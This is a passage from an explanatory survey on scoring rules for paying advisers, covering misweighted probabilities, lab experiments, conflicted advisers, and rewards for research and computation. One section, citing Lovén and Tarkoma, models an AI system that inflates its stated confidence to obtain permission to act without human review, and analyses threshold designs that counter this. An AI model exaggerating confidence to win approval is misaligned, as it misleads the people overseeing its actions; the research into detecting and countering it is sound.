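rp + (1 − r)(1 + r)/2 = rp − r²/2 + 1/2.

This is the same decision scoring rule, with its fee of one half. If a project can only succeed or fail, the principal can therefore follow the adviser's recommendation and pay him using a price list whose first option in every row is "the prize if the project succeeds". Recommending a better project improves that option.

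### Advisers who misweigh probabilities

Many experiments suggest that people give small probabilities too much weight in their choices and large ones too little. Carvalho studies an adviser who does this when the principal pays him the inverse utility of a proper score. The adviser orders the outcomes by how much they pay. He then replaces the probability p of the better-paid outcome with a weight W(p), and gives the other outcome the weight 1 − W(p). Carvalho uses a formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices between gains,

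W(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61,

which gives W(0.8) = 0.607. The payment has removed the curve in the adviser's utility, so he behaves exactly like a risk-neutral adviser who believes 0.607, and that is what he reports.

When all the scores are negative, the weighting starts from the worse-paid outcome and uses a slightly different γ, and he reports 0.743. Adding a constant to every payment can therefore change his report by turning losses into gains, though it would not change a risk-neutral adviser's report.

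Carvalho shows how to measure W with events of known probability and then work back from a report of 0.607 to the belief of 0.8. But the correction depends on using the right model of how people weigh outcomes. Under another model he also considers, the same belief leads to a report of 0.569.

Whether the lottery payment also fails with such an adviser depends on when he weights the probabilities. If he first works out his overall chance of winning and then weights it, he still prefers a larger chance to a smaller one, so he reports honestly. Hossain and Okui prove this for a version of prospect theory, provided he doesn't regard losing as a gain. A consolation prize can violate that condition. In that version of the theory, he applies W to the probabilities of both winning and losing, and the two weights needn't add up to 1. With the formula above, and utility equal to money, he would value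 an even chance of 100 or 90 at about 80, less than a sure 90.

If he instead weights the chance of rain first and takes the odds on each lottery ticket at face value, he chooses between tickets as though he believed 0.607, and reports 0.607. He may also recommend the wrong act. He gives an even chance of a ticket that is certain to win a weight of only 0.42, so he would prefer an act that is sure to earn 45 to the gamble between 100 and nothing. A price list avoids the misreport if he considers one row at a time and weights the chance of rain the same way as a stated percentage. He is then indifferent between the two options at 80%, however much he distorts both.

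### What people did in the laboratory

Early evidence on lottery payments was discouraging. Hossain and Okui report a 1999 study by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which these payments didn't make people act as if they were risk-neutral, and did much worse than money.

Hossain and Okui's own experiments were more favourable. At Hokkaido University, 153 students forecast the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls whose composition they knew. After ten practice rounds, each student made one forecast for money and one for a lottery payment, in random order. The money rule paid 600 yen minus 800 times the squared error. Under the lottery rule, the student won 600 yen or lost 200, with probabilities set so that any given report earned the same average payment as under the money rule. The forecasts were closer to the true probability under the lottery rule. In a second experiment, 62 students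 in Hong Kong estimated a company's earnings from ten analysts' forecasts over 40 rounds, and the two rules did equally well. Theory also predicts this result, because even a risk-averse person should report the average honestly under the money rule when the uncertainty is symmetric.

Many people may still misreport under a method that does better than the quadratic rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether explaining the lottery payment makes people more truthful. They told University of Pittsburgh students the chance that a red urn had been selected (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8), then asked them to report how likely they thought it was, for a chance to win $8. An honest student only had to repeat the number. About 60 students played ten rounds in each version of the experiment, and the instructions always said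 that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning.

The versions differed in how much they revealed about the payment. This table gives the share of reports that differed from the stated chance.

| What the students saw | All rounds | Stated chance 0.5 | Any other stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
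| No numbers about the payment | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Their chances after each round only: rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Their chances after each round only: rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% |

More information about the payment made the reports less truthful. When the stated chance wasn't 0.5, 28.3% of the reports from students who saw the numbers erred towards 0.5, compared with 5.8% from students who saw no numbers. False reports differed from the stated chance by 17 percentage points on average. Dislike of risk didn't explain the errors, because a separate measure of it didn't predict who would misreport.

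The students' comments suggest why their reports were pulled towards 0.5. One noticed that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was, and mostly stuck to it. Someone who believes 0.8 and reports 0.7 lowers their chance of winning from 96% to 91% if it is the likelier urn, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is the other. This looks attractive to someone who forgets that the first case is four times as likely, and it lowers the overall chance by only one percentage point, or eight cents. The pull disappeared when the calculator showed students the overall chance, so some of them had probably failed to combine the probabilities. Danz and colleagues also had people choose directly among the pairs of chances, without a forecasting task, and a large majority still didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance.

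Healy points out that a designer can't remove this temptation by choosing a different proper rule. Under any smooth proper rule, a report slightly below an honest 0.8 must add four times as much to the payment in the unlikely case as it takes away in the likely one, or honesty wouldn't be the best report. A designer can still present the choice differently, as a price list does, but the evidence for price lists is thin. According to Danz and colleagues, Holt and Smith tried the quadratic rule and two price-list methods with a known chance of 0.5, and between 20% and 33% of reports were false.

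Misreports of this size can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When they withheld the numbers about the payment, men were more overconfident than women, and this helped explain the difference in entry, as in the original study. When they showed the numbers, the gap in confidence disappeared, and confidence no longer helped explain who entered.

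In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This checks the calculations but adds no new participants. A newer experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the lottery payment and another incentive-compatible method with asking people online for their beliefs for no reward. A research blog's account of the experiment, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, reports that the theoretically better methods didn't always produce better data.

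Withholding the numbers worked well for students who only had to repeat a probability. It would probably work less well for a professional adviser, who will see many payments and can learn the rule from them. Students who received feedback after each round began as truthfully as those who saw no numbers, but by the end were misreporting much more often. An adviser who must do research to form a belief may also want to know what he will earn for doing it.

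These forecasting experiments don't show how the lottery payment affects recommendations. Reporting 0.7 instead of a true belief of 0.8 lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, while recommending the sure 36 over the gamble lowers it by 14 points. An adviser is more likely to notice the larger loss, but Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink's result is a reason to test the payment on recommendations before relying on it.

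## Paying an adviser who cares which decision is made

An adviser may gain from a decision in addition to what the principal pays him. Suppose rain would do 100,000 in damage to an uncovered concert, and a tent costing 50,000 would prevent all of the damage. The principal hires the tent if the adviser reports a chance of rain of at least 0.5. She pays him k times the quadratic score, and the tent company pays him a commission B if she hires its tent.

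If the adviser believes the chance of rain is 0.4, he can make the principal hire the tent by reporting 0.5, which lowers his expected score payment by 0.01k. He therefore lies if B is more than 0.01k. If he believes the chance is 0.2, the same report lowers his expected payment by 0.09k. With k = 1,000 and B = 40, he lies at a belief of 0.4, where lying costs him 10, but not at 0.2, where it would cost him 90. He lies whenever his belief is between 0.3 and 0.5. Hiring the tent wastes 10,000 of the principal's money on average when his belief is 0.4, and nearly 20,000 when it is just above 0.3.

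The adviser lies whenever his belief is less than √(B/k) below the threshold, so the principal must pay four times as much for accuracy to halve that distance. Even with k = 100,000, he lies at beliefs between 0.48 and 0.5. No finite k eliminates the lying, because the expected pay he loses by lying approaches zero as his belief approaches 0.5, while the commission stays at 40.

A different scoring rule can narrow the range more cheaply. Suppose she pays 1,000 if the outcome he rated likelier happens, which is the zero-one rule. At a belief of 0.48, he expects 520 from an honest report and 480 from claiming that rain is likelier, so the commission exactly covers the 40 he loses by lying. He again lies only above 0.48, but the payment scale is a hundredth as large. Still, no proper rule with finite payments closes the range completely. Its curve G has no jumps, so the expected pay he loses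 by reporting across the threshold falls gradually to zero as his belief approaches it.

### Deducting what the adviser gains

The principal can instead subtract the adviser's gain from his pay, as Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes. Write C(r, y) for her payment, a for the decision that follows report r, and b(a, y) for what that decision is worth to the adviser when the outcome is y. Boutilier calls the payment a compensation rule and the adviser's total the net score:

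net score = C(r, y) + b(a, y).

The adviser maximises this total, so the total has to be proper. A compensation rule therefore keeps him honest exactly when it has the form

C(r, y) = S(r, y) − b(a, y)

for some proper scoring rule S, and honesty is strictly best exactly when S is strictly proper. In the example, the principal deducts 40 whenever she hires the tent. An adviser who believes 0.4 then faces these expected amounts:

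| Report | Score payment | Commission | Total without deduction | Total with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 760 | 0 | 760 | 760 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 40 | 790 | 750 |

The deduction has to be exact. If she deducts 39, the remaining 1 still makes him lie when his belief is within about 0.03 of the threshold. If the tent company pays the commission only when it rains, she should deduct it only when it rains.

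A deduction can also make him prefer to say nothing. Suppose k is only 40 and he believes the chance of rain is 0.5. An honest report brings him 30 in total, but he would get 40 by staying silent if he expected her to hire the tent anyway. Boutilier shows that he always has reason to take part if his net score for an honest report is at least what his favourite decision would bring him. The smallest payment that ensures this is 40 when she doesn't hire the tent and nothing when she does. He then gets 40 whichever she decides, so he gains nothing by lying or by being accurate.

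Compensating the adviser can be expensive when he has a large stake in the decision and his interests are opposed to the principal's. In the published version of his paper, Boutilier recommends that the principal use advisers who mostly want what she wants, who have little at stake, or whom she can require to make a forecast. He thinks employees often meet the first condition and outside consultants the second. An adviser who always prefers the decision best for the principal needs no compensation.

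If she keeps her threshold secret instead of making deductions, the adviser still has a reason to misreport. Suppose he thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding 0.01 to his report then raises his chance of the commission by five percentage points, which is worth 2 to him. With k = 1,000 and a belief of 0.45, he does best to add 0.1 and report 0.55. Without secrecy he would tell a large lie when his belief was near the threshold, and now he tells a smaller one over a wider range of beliefs. With a compensation rule she can keep the threshold secret safely, because she only has to promise to deduct the value to him of whatever decision she makes.

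Boutilier also suggests that a sufficiently curved score could restore honesty if the decision-maker chose partly at random, so that the chance of hiring rose smoothly with the report. The calculation for the secret threshold is evidence against this. More curvature shrinks the added 0.1, but never to zero as long as a slightly higher report makes the commission more likely.

In a market, the principal may have to compensate every trader who has a stake in her decision. Boutilier finds that this subsidy seems to grow in proportion to the number of such traders, even if they all want the same thing. But he cites work by Hanson and Oprea in which a manipulator made a market more accurate, because the chance to profit from correcting him attracted other traders.

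### When she knows his gain only roughly

The principal can't just ask the adviser how large his commission is, since he could reduce the deduction by understating it. Boutilier mentions preliminary results with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that the principal cannot in general elicit both the forecast and the adviser's interests truthfully. But she may still know that the commission is between 30 and 50, in which case she can deduct 40.

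Boutilier works out the damage in three steps. First, if the decision-maker knows each of the adviser's possible benefits to within δ, he can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if she sets every estimate at the same point in its range, such as the midpoint. In the example δ is 20, but he can gain only 10, because she knows he gets nothing if she doesn't hire the tent.

Second, the curvature of the scoring rule limits how far he will misreport for that gain. Under the quadratic rule with k = 1,000, a gain of 10 makes a misreport worthwhile only up to √(10/1,000) = 0.1. If the commission is really 50, he exaggerates the chance of rain at beliefs between 0.4 and 0.5. If it is really 30, the deduction is larger than the commission, so he understates the chance at beliefs between 0.5 and 0.6.

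Third, if the adviser's true belief is near the threshold and he misreports it as being on the other side, the principal loses little, because the two decisions are equally good at the threshold. Here the principal's expected loss is at most 10,000, compared with about 22,000 if the commission is 50 and she deducts nothing. Reducing her uncertainty to a quarter would halve the maximum loss.

She can do better by concentrating the curvature at the threshold. With the zero-one rule at the same scale, a gain of 10 makes lying worthwhile only when the adviser's belief is within 0.005 of the threshold, so she loses at most 500. Boutilier recommends bending the curve most sharply at the thresholds where a wrong decision would lose her the most. His tighter bounds assume that every misreport costs the adviser at least in proportion to its size. No convex curve can satisfy this at every belief, because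 it would need a corner at every point, but for a yes-or-no event a curve can have a corner at each threshold.

### When money is worth more in one outcome

An adviser who doesn't care what the principal decides may still misreport if the outcome changes what her payment is worth to him. Suppose an umbrella seller believes the chance of rain is 0.6. Rain would make him so rich that a prize would be worth only half as much to him as in dry weather. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, shows that under a lottery-ticket payment, his report p and his belief μ are related by

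p/(1 − p) = μ/(1 − μ) × (value of the prize if it rains)/(value if it stays dry).

The seller's odds of 1.5 become 0.75, so he reports a probability of about 0.43, and the principal doesn't hire the tent. The lottery-ticket payment keeps him honest only if the prize is worth the same to him in both outcomes. Tsakas reports that Kadane and Winkler derived the same condition in 1988 for matching probabilities. In that method, the adviser names the probability at which a random chance of winning a prize is worth as much to him as winning it if it rains.

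Someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.43 and values the prize equally whether or not it rains would accept and refuse exactly the same bets as this seller. The principal therefore can't tell the two apart with any set of bets on rain.

Tsakas proposes a test that shows only whether someone has misreported, and in which direction. It requires an action by the principal that would make the event more likely. Suppose she asks a supporter of a candidate how likely the candidate is to win, and pays him with a chance of a $10,000 prize. She then offers a choice between two coin tosses:

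- Toss A gives him the prize and also sends a $10,000 donation to the campaign if the coin lands heads. Neither happens if it lands tails.
- Toss B gives him the prize if the coin lands heads and sends the donation if it lands tails.

Each toss gives both the prize and the donation a one-half chance, so his wish for the candidate to win doesn't favour either toss. The tosses differ only in whether the prize comes with the donation. If the prize is worth more to him when the candidate wins, he prefers to receive it when a win is more likely, so he chooses A. The formula implies he has also overstated the chance of a win. If he chooses B, he has understated it, and if he is indifferent, he reported honestly.

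The principal must know that the donation helps, but not by how much. The coin must be fair, and the donation must not change how the adviser values the prize except through the chance of a win. She should also pay for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, so he can't use one to insure against the other. The test won't work for rain, which she can't influence. It also won't detect the adviser with the tent commission, who may value money equally in all weathers and still lie. Tsakas proves that the test works in theory but doesn't try it on people.

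### Raising the threshold

Sometimes the principal knows what the adviser gains from a decision but can't deduct it from the adviser's pay. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) have in mind an AI system that states its confidence before it acts without human review. Its training rewards it both for being accurate and for getting permission to act, and the person who gives permission can't change those rewards. She can choose only how the chance of approval depends on the confidence the system states.

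Lovén and Tarkoma begin by proving that if the chance of approval changes smoothly with the report, an honest report isn't the adviser's best choice wherever a slightly different report would change that chance. A small exaggeration raises the chance of approval in proportion to its size, but lowers the adviser's expected pay only in proportion to the square of its size. They credit the core of this result to Boutilier.

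Their new result concerns how the principal makes the chance of approval depend on the report. The only approval rule that keeps every adviser honest ignores the report. If the chance of approval instead rises in a straight line with the report, the quadratic scoring rule makes every adviser exaggerate by the same amount (unless this would take the report above 1), and she can subtract that amount to recover each belief. But a straight line can't approve everyone above her break-even belief and no one below it. Whenever some other approval rule can, her best rule isn't a straight line, and it makes some advisers misreport.

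However, she can still make the right decision every time by raising the threshold. In the tent example, the break-even belief is 0.5, and an adviser with that belief would pay up to 40 for the commission. Raising his report from 0.5 to 0.7 costs him 1,000 × 0.2² = 40. Lovén and Tarkoma call 0.7 the reserve report. If she hires the tent only at reports of 0.7 or more, this happens:

| Belief | Cost of reporting 0.7 | Best report | Tent |
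|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.49 | 44.1 | 0.49 | No |
| 0.51 | 36.1 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.8 | Yes |

She hires the tent exactly when his belief is above 0.5, so she loses nothing when he lies. The same method works for every strictly proper rule, and she doesn't need to know how common each belief is. But the reserve depends on the rule, and would be about 0.64 under the logarithmic rule at the same scale.

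The chance of approval can rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at the reserve, provided it rises steeply enough. In this example, a steady rise from 0 at a report of 0.6 to 1 at a report of 0.7 is enough. If the rise is slightly too shallow, the loss grows only with the cube of the shortfall.

The method assumes that she knows the adviser's gain relative to his pay for accuracy, but it tolerates small errors fairly well. If the commission is really between 30 and 50 and she sets the threshold at 0.7, he gets the tent chosen once his belief reaches a level between about 0.48 and 0.53. She then loses less than 3,000, compared with up to 10,000 when she deducted 40 and kept the threshold at 0.5. Exaggerating enough to cross a distant threshold already costs him a good deal of his pay for accuracy, so an extra 10 in commission leads him to exaggerate only a little more.

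The gain must also be small enough for a reserve to exist. With k = 1,000, claiming that rain is certain costs an adviser who thinks the chance is 0.5 only 250. If the commission is 500, she can approve only reports of certainty, and only half the time. This again separates beliefs above 0.5 from those below, but it denies approval to half of the advisers who should get it.

Lovén and Tarkoma also assume a single yes-or-no outcome, a one-off decision, and a principal who commits to her rule in advance. In their model, the adviser's score depends on the outcome even when the principal withholds approval. The model therefore suits events like rain, which can be observed whatever she decides, better than actions whose results nobody would see if she blocked them.

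Raising the threshold doesn't make the reports reliable. A report of 0.7 could come from any belief between 0.5 and 0.7, which is a problem if an insurer also uses the report to set a premium. If the principal has the power to deduct exactly what approval is worth to the adviser, she can get honest reports. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this doesn't improve her decisions when a reserve exists.

### Signs of distortion

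These models predict a pattern that a principal can look for in past reports. If she keeps the threshold at 0.5 and deducts nothing, the adviser with a commission of 40 reports exactly 0.5 for every belief between 0.3 and 0.5. If his beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a fifth of his reports are exactly 0.5, none fall between 0.3 and 0.5, and it rains on only about 40% of the days for which he reports 0.5.

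Reports may cluster at 0.5 because people like round numbers. The principal can test this by moving the threshold to 0.47 and checking whether the cluster moves too. An adviser who expects this test can spread out his false reports. If he believes the chance of rain is 0.4, reporting 0.5 costs him 10 and reporting 0.53 costs him 16.9, still well below his commission. But the range below the threshold would still be empty, and it would still rain less often than he forecast.

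A client can detect an adviser's exaggeration by comparing his forecasts with outcomes, but she may need many outcomes. Lovén and Tarkoma calculate that the number needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting an exaggeration of 0.1 takes roughly a hundred outcomes and detecting one of 0.01 takes roughly ten thousand. If several advisers forecast the same event, a shared exaggeration may look like a real change in the odds, but forecasts bunched at the decision threshold can still reveal it. With one adviser and a single decision, she has no pattern to examine and must find out who else is paying him.

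## Paying for the work of finding out or computing an answer

An adviser with no stake in the decision may still choose not to gather information if it costs him more than it earns him. Suppose he thinks the chance of rain is 0.5, and data from a weather station would move his belief to 0.9 or 0.1. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (y − r)², where r is the probability he reports and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. He expects 0.75 if he reports 0.5 without the data and 0.91 if he gets the data first. If the largest payment is £1,000, the data raise his expected pay by £160. If they cost £200, he will do without them and honestly report 0.5.

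The curve G from the first section determines how much an adviser gains from any evidence. His expected pay is the height of the curve at his prior if he reports now, and the average height at the beliefs he might reach if he looks at the evidence first. The evidence raises his expected pay by the difference, which is never negative because G is convex. Under a strictly proper rule, it is positive for any evidence that might change his belief. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, by Clemen, describes this reward for expertise, but it may be too small to cover the cost of the evidence. A principal who knows that the data cost £200 can cover that by raising the largest payment above £1,250. If she can't afford that, she has to change the shape of the rule.

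### The largest reward within fixed limits

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the proper rule that rewards the adviser most for getting evidence when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. With a prior of 0.5, the best is the zero-one rule, which pays 1 if the adviser names the right side. He expects 0.5 without the data and 0.9 with them. The data now raise his expected payment by 0.4, so he will buy them for £200 even if the largest payment is only £1,000.

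The best curve is a V with its corner at the prior, the same place as in Liu and Saona's rule for risk-averse advisers. To see why, suppose the curve of any proper rule is replaced with two straight lines that join its height at the prior to its heights at the two edges of the graph. The original curve is convex, so it never rises above these lines. The replacement therefore never lowers the pay the adviser expects after seeing the evidence, and it leaves the pay he expects beforehand unchanged. The lines are also no steeper at the edges than the original curve, so the payments stay within their limits.

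The next table gives the reward for four kinds of evidence. The last row is the radar image from the second section.

| Prior | Belief after the evidence | Quadratic rule | Zero-one rule | Best rule for this prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 or 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 or 0 (40% each), otherwise still 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 (60%) or 0.5 (40%) | 0.06 | 0 | 0.15 |

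The quadratic reward equals the variance of the adviser's later belief, so it is very small for weak evidence. The zero-one rule pays nothing for the radar image, because an adviser who says "dry" beforehand can do no better than say "dry" again after seeing it. The best rule for a prior of 0.2 can pay 1 if the adviser reported more than 0.2 and it rains, 0.25 if he reported less than 0.2 and it stays dry, and nothing otherwise. At a belief of 0.2, both reports have the same expected pay, so evidence that favours either one raises the pay he can expect.

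As with Liu and Saona's rule, the principal needs to know the adviser's prior but not his evidence or its cost. If the cost of the weather data is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5, the adviser buys the data 80% of the time under the zero-one rule and 32% under the quadratic rule.

A V-shaped rule is not strictly proper, but the principal can again mix in a little of a strictly proper rule, and Li and colleagues note that this barely reduces the reward. With nine parts of the zero-one rule and one part of the quadratic, the adviser still gains 0.376 from the data, but he loses only 0.009 by reporting 0.6 instead of 0.9.

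If the principal doesn't know the prior, the quadratic rule is a reasonable choice. Li and colleagues prove that when the best rule would give a reward of c, the quadratic rule gives at least c². The first two rows of the table show this worst case. No rule designed without knowing the prior can guarantee much more. For c = 0.01, the quadratic rule guarantees 0.0001, and no such rule guarantees more than about 0.0009.

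The paper grew out of peer grading, in which students earn marks by predicting how the teaching staff will grade another student's work. Suppose there are ten criteria, each as likely to be a pass as a fail, and a careful reading reveals each grade with probability 1/10. If the teacher scores each prediction one if right and zero if wrong, then averages the ten scores, careful reading raises a student's expected score by only 0.05. If the student may choose the one criterion that counts, careful reading raises it by 0.33, because she has a 65% chance of being certain of at least one grade.

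However, a student who can study the criteria one at a time will stop as soon as she is certain of one. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) studies this case and uses two families of rules. The first adds up a score for each task and cuts off the total at zero and at the budget. This cutoff can make the rule improper unless the designer chooses the scores carefully. The second sets a threshold, and Li and colleagues describe the resulting design as requiring several correct predictions instead of one.

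### Rewarding precision

The zero-one rule suits evidence that the adviser gathers all at once. Suppose instead that one source has already brought his probability to 0.7, and a second would move it to 0.8 or 0.6. He will name the same side either way, so the second source adds nothing to his expected pay under the zero-one rule, but adds 0.01 under the quadratic rule.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study an adviser who has to forecast tomorrow's toss of a biased coin. The coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Today he can toss it as often as he likes, at a cost of c per toss. After seeing k heads in n tosses, he puts the chance of heads at (k + 1)/(n + 2). The model also fits an adviser who forecasts which of two advertisements a user will click and can first pay any number of people to choose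 between them.

If his current belief is q, one more toss raises his expected quadratic score by

q(1 − q)/(n + 3)².

With c = 0.0001, an adviser who looks one toss ahead stops after about 47 tosses if his belief is near 0.5, and after about 27 if it is near 0.1. Under another smooth rule, the gain from a toss is also roughly proportional to how sharply the curve G bends at q. He therefore tosses more often where the curve bends more. From this Neyman and colleagues derive an "incentivization index",

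the integral from 0 to 1 of [x(1 − x)/G″(x)]^(1/4) dx,

and prove that for small c and well-behaved rules, his average error is about 0.95 × c^(1/4) times the index. For the quadratic rule with c = 0.0001, the error is about 0.05.

To halve the adviser's error, the principal must pay him sixteen times as much. The adviser needs four times as many tosses, and by then each additional toss is worth a sixteenth as much to him.

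To compare rules, Neyman and colleagues scale them so that an adviser who knows the coin's bias exactly earns 1 on average, and one who reports 0.5 without tossing earns nothing. The index is then 0.279 for the quadratic rule, 0.260 for the logarithmic rule and 0.253 for the best possible rule. The best rule, like the logarithmic rule, bends most sharply near 0 and 1. The principal would have to pay about 50% more to get the best rule's precision from the quadratic rule. Their simulations suggest that the index also predicts behaviour reasonably well when tosses cost more.

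The ranking depends on holding average pay fixed, which allows the logarithmic rule's unlimited penalties. Li and colleagues instead fix the range of payments, and their adviser makes a single choice of whether to look. A zero-one rule is best in that setting, but its index in the coin model is infinite because its curve is straight except at the corner.

### A share that pays for research

Both approaches reward an adviser for being better informed, whether or not the information helps the principal. They also require an outcome that the principal can observe whatever she decides. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a principal who must choose between projects without knowing what evidence her advisers can obtain, what it costs them, or whether they obtained it.

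In their payment scheme, she measures her utility, u, relative to what she could expect from the best project without any research. Each of the n advisers receives u/(n + 1), and she keeps the same share.

They measure the scheme by its regret, which here means how much worse she does than if she could order the research herself and pay only its cost. Let v be the expected utility that the ideal research would bring her before costs. They prove that her regret is at most

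n·v/(n + 1),

that no other scheme guarantees less, and that only this one achieves the bound. (As with earlier results, she may pay differently if an outcome occurs that the advisers had given probability zero.)

With one adviser, the share is one half. The radar image from the tent example improves the principal's expected result by 8,000, so an adviser with a half share expects to receive 4,000 of that. If the image is free, the principal gives away 4,000 that she could have kept. If it costs slightly more than 4,000, the adviser doesn't buy it, and she misses a net gain of almost 4,000. A smaller share reduces the first loss and increases the second. With the 2% share in the second section, the adviser would have bought the image only if it cost less than 160.

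A half share also exposes the adviser to large losses. Without research, the principal would leave the stage uncovered and expect to lose 20,000, so the adviser's share is measured from that loss. If the image shows a 50% chance of rain, she hires the tent for 30,000, and the adviser owes her half of the extra 10,000, or 5,000. Once he has seen the image, he would rather withdraw. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the scheme can't be used where the law protects advisers from such losses, but that the problem disappears if the principal can always walk away with a utility of zero.

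The bound is much weaker with many advisers. Nine advisers together take nine tenths of the gain, even if only one knows anything useful. The bound also applies only to the equilibrium that is best for the principal. If the project needs evidence from two advisers, neither has a reason to look for it while the other does nothing, so both doing nothing is also an equilibrium.

She can improve the bound if she knows more. If research never costs more than 1% of what it is worth, a single adviser with a 10% share will buy enough of it to leave her at least 81% of its value. The method comes from work by Chassang. If three advisers can all obtain the same kinds of evidence at the same prices, and any missing piece makes the rest worthless, the best shares are 6/17, 3/17 and 2/17. Her regret is then at most 11/17 of v instead of three quarters. Identical advisers get different shares because she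 doesn't know how many pieces of evidence the decision will need. If one expensive piece is enough, a single large share pays for it. If she needs three pieces, they can't all be expensive, or the research wouldn't be worth doing, so some of the shares can be smaller.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also report their earlier result that only fixed shares elicit the best recommendation without sometimes making irrelevant evidence more attractive than relevant evidence. Even the rule my − m²/2 can favor irrelevant evidence, because it pays him for a more exact estimate of a project that she would choose anyway.

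### Charging for computation

Sometimes an adviser has all the evidence he needs but hasn't worked out what it implies. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) treat this work as part of the decision and let it lower the agent's utility. The agent chooses a program, which determines his action. His utility depends on the state of the world, the action and the program's complexity, which can represent its running time, the memory it uses or how hard it is to think of.

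In their example, someone sees a number and may answer "prime", "not prime" or "pass". A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. Suppose he thinks "prime" and "not prime" are equally likely to be right. A quick test costs him $5 of effort and settles the question in nine cases out of ten, while a full test always settles it but costs $1,200. He should run the quick test and pass if it doesn't settle the question, for an expected gain of about $895. The full test isn't worth running because it costs more than the $1,000 he would earn for a right answer.

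The decision-maker doesn't know in advance how long a program will run or whether its answer will be right, so the model gives him probabilities for both. Some of the possibilities he considers may contradict mathematics. For example, before doing the division, he may think there is some chance that 91 is prime.

An agent can use the same model to decide when to stop reading evidence. Suppose a fact is equally likely to be true or false, each signal is right with probability 0.7, reading a signal costs 0.02, and a correct guess earns 1. The agent does best to read until the signals on one side outnumber those on the other by three. He is then 93% sure and has read 6.4 signals on average. If a correct guess earned 1.5, he would do best to wait for a lead of four, which would make him 97% sure.

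An agent who looks only one step ahead stops too early. For example, he may be 70% sure of his guess after one signal. A second signal can confirm the guess or bring him back to 50%, but neither result gives him a reason to change it, so the second signal has value only because he may then read a third.

Halpern and colleagues use this rule to explain why people give too much weight to early evidence. Suppose two people both stop reading when either answer leads by three, but one starts with a lead of one for "false" and the other with a lead of one for "true". The signals arrive in the order false, false, true, true, true, true. The first person stops after two signals, convinced that the claim is false, while the second reads all six and becomes convinced that it is true. Both behave sensibly given the effort reading takes. A principal who pays for a correct answer should therefore expect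 her adviser to ignore late evidence, and may want to put the most reliable sources first.

Charging for computation also changes what counts as valuable information. Suppose a secret worth $1,000,000 is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change anyone's belief about the secret, so they have no value by the usual calculation. But they reduce the number of possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. If each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, the average cost of opening the safe falls from about $550 million to about $524, which makes the safe worth opening.

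The charge can cover running a program and even thinking of it, but the model still assumes that the agent picks the best program given his beliefs. Working out which program is best may be harder than the original problem, and the model doesn't charge him for that work. The next section considers standards for decision-makers who can't work out which program is best.

### Buying a count with one random test

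A principal can also use a scoring rule to pay for the answer to a computation that it can't carry out. For example, the formula "(A or B) and C" is true for three of the eight possible ways to assign true or false to its variables. With hundreds of variables, testing one assignment is still easy, but nobody knows a fast general method for counting all the assignments that make the formula true.

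Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, show how a principal can buy the count from someone with much more computing power. (They call the buyer the verifier and the seller the prover.) The procedure has three steps:

1. The adviser reports a count, and the principal divides it by the number of possible assignments to get a fraction r.
2. She picks one assignment at random and tests it. Let b be 1 if it makes the formula true and 0 if it doesn't.
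3. She pays him 1 − (b − r)².

The chance that b is 1 equals the true fraction, so he is like a weather forecaster who knows the true chance of rain. Any wrong count earns him less on average than the right one. For the small formula, an honest report of 3/8 earns him 49/64 on average, and a report of 4/8 earns him 48/64.

The principal never checks the count. She relies on the adviser wanting the money, whereas an ordinary proof has to convince her even if he wants to deceive her. Azar and Micali prove that one message is enough for every problem in the class #P, which contains counting problems of this kind, and that ordinary one-message proofs can't do as much unless a widely held conjecture about computational difficulty is false. This advantage disappears when the number of rounds may grow with the size of the problem, because rational proofs and ordinary interactive proofs can then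 settle the same questions.

### Why a tiny penalty matters

Twenty variables have 2²⁰ (about a million) possible assignments. A report that is off by one assignment makes r wrong by 2⁻²⁰ and lowers the adviser's expected payment by 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. Even if the largest payment were £1 million, he would lose only about a millionth of a pound.

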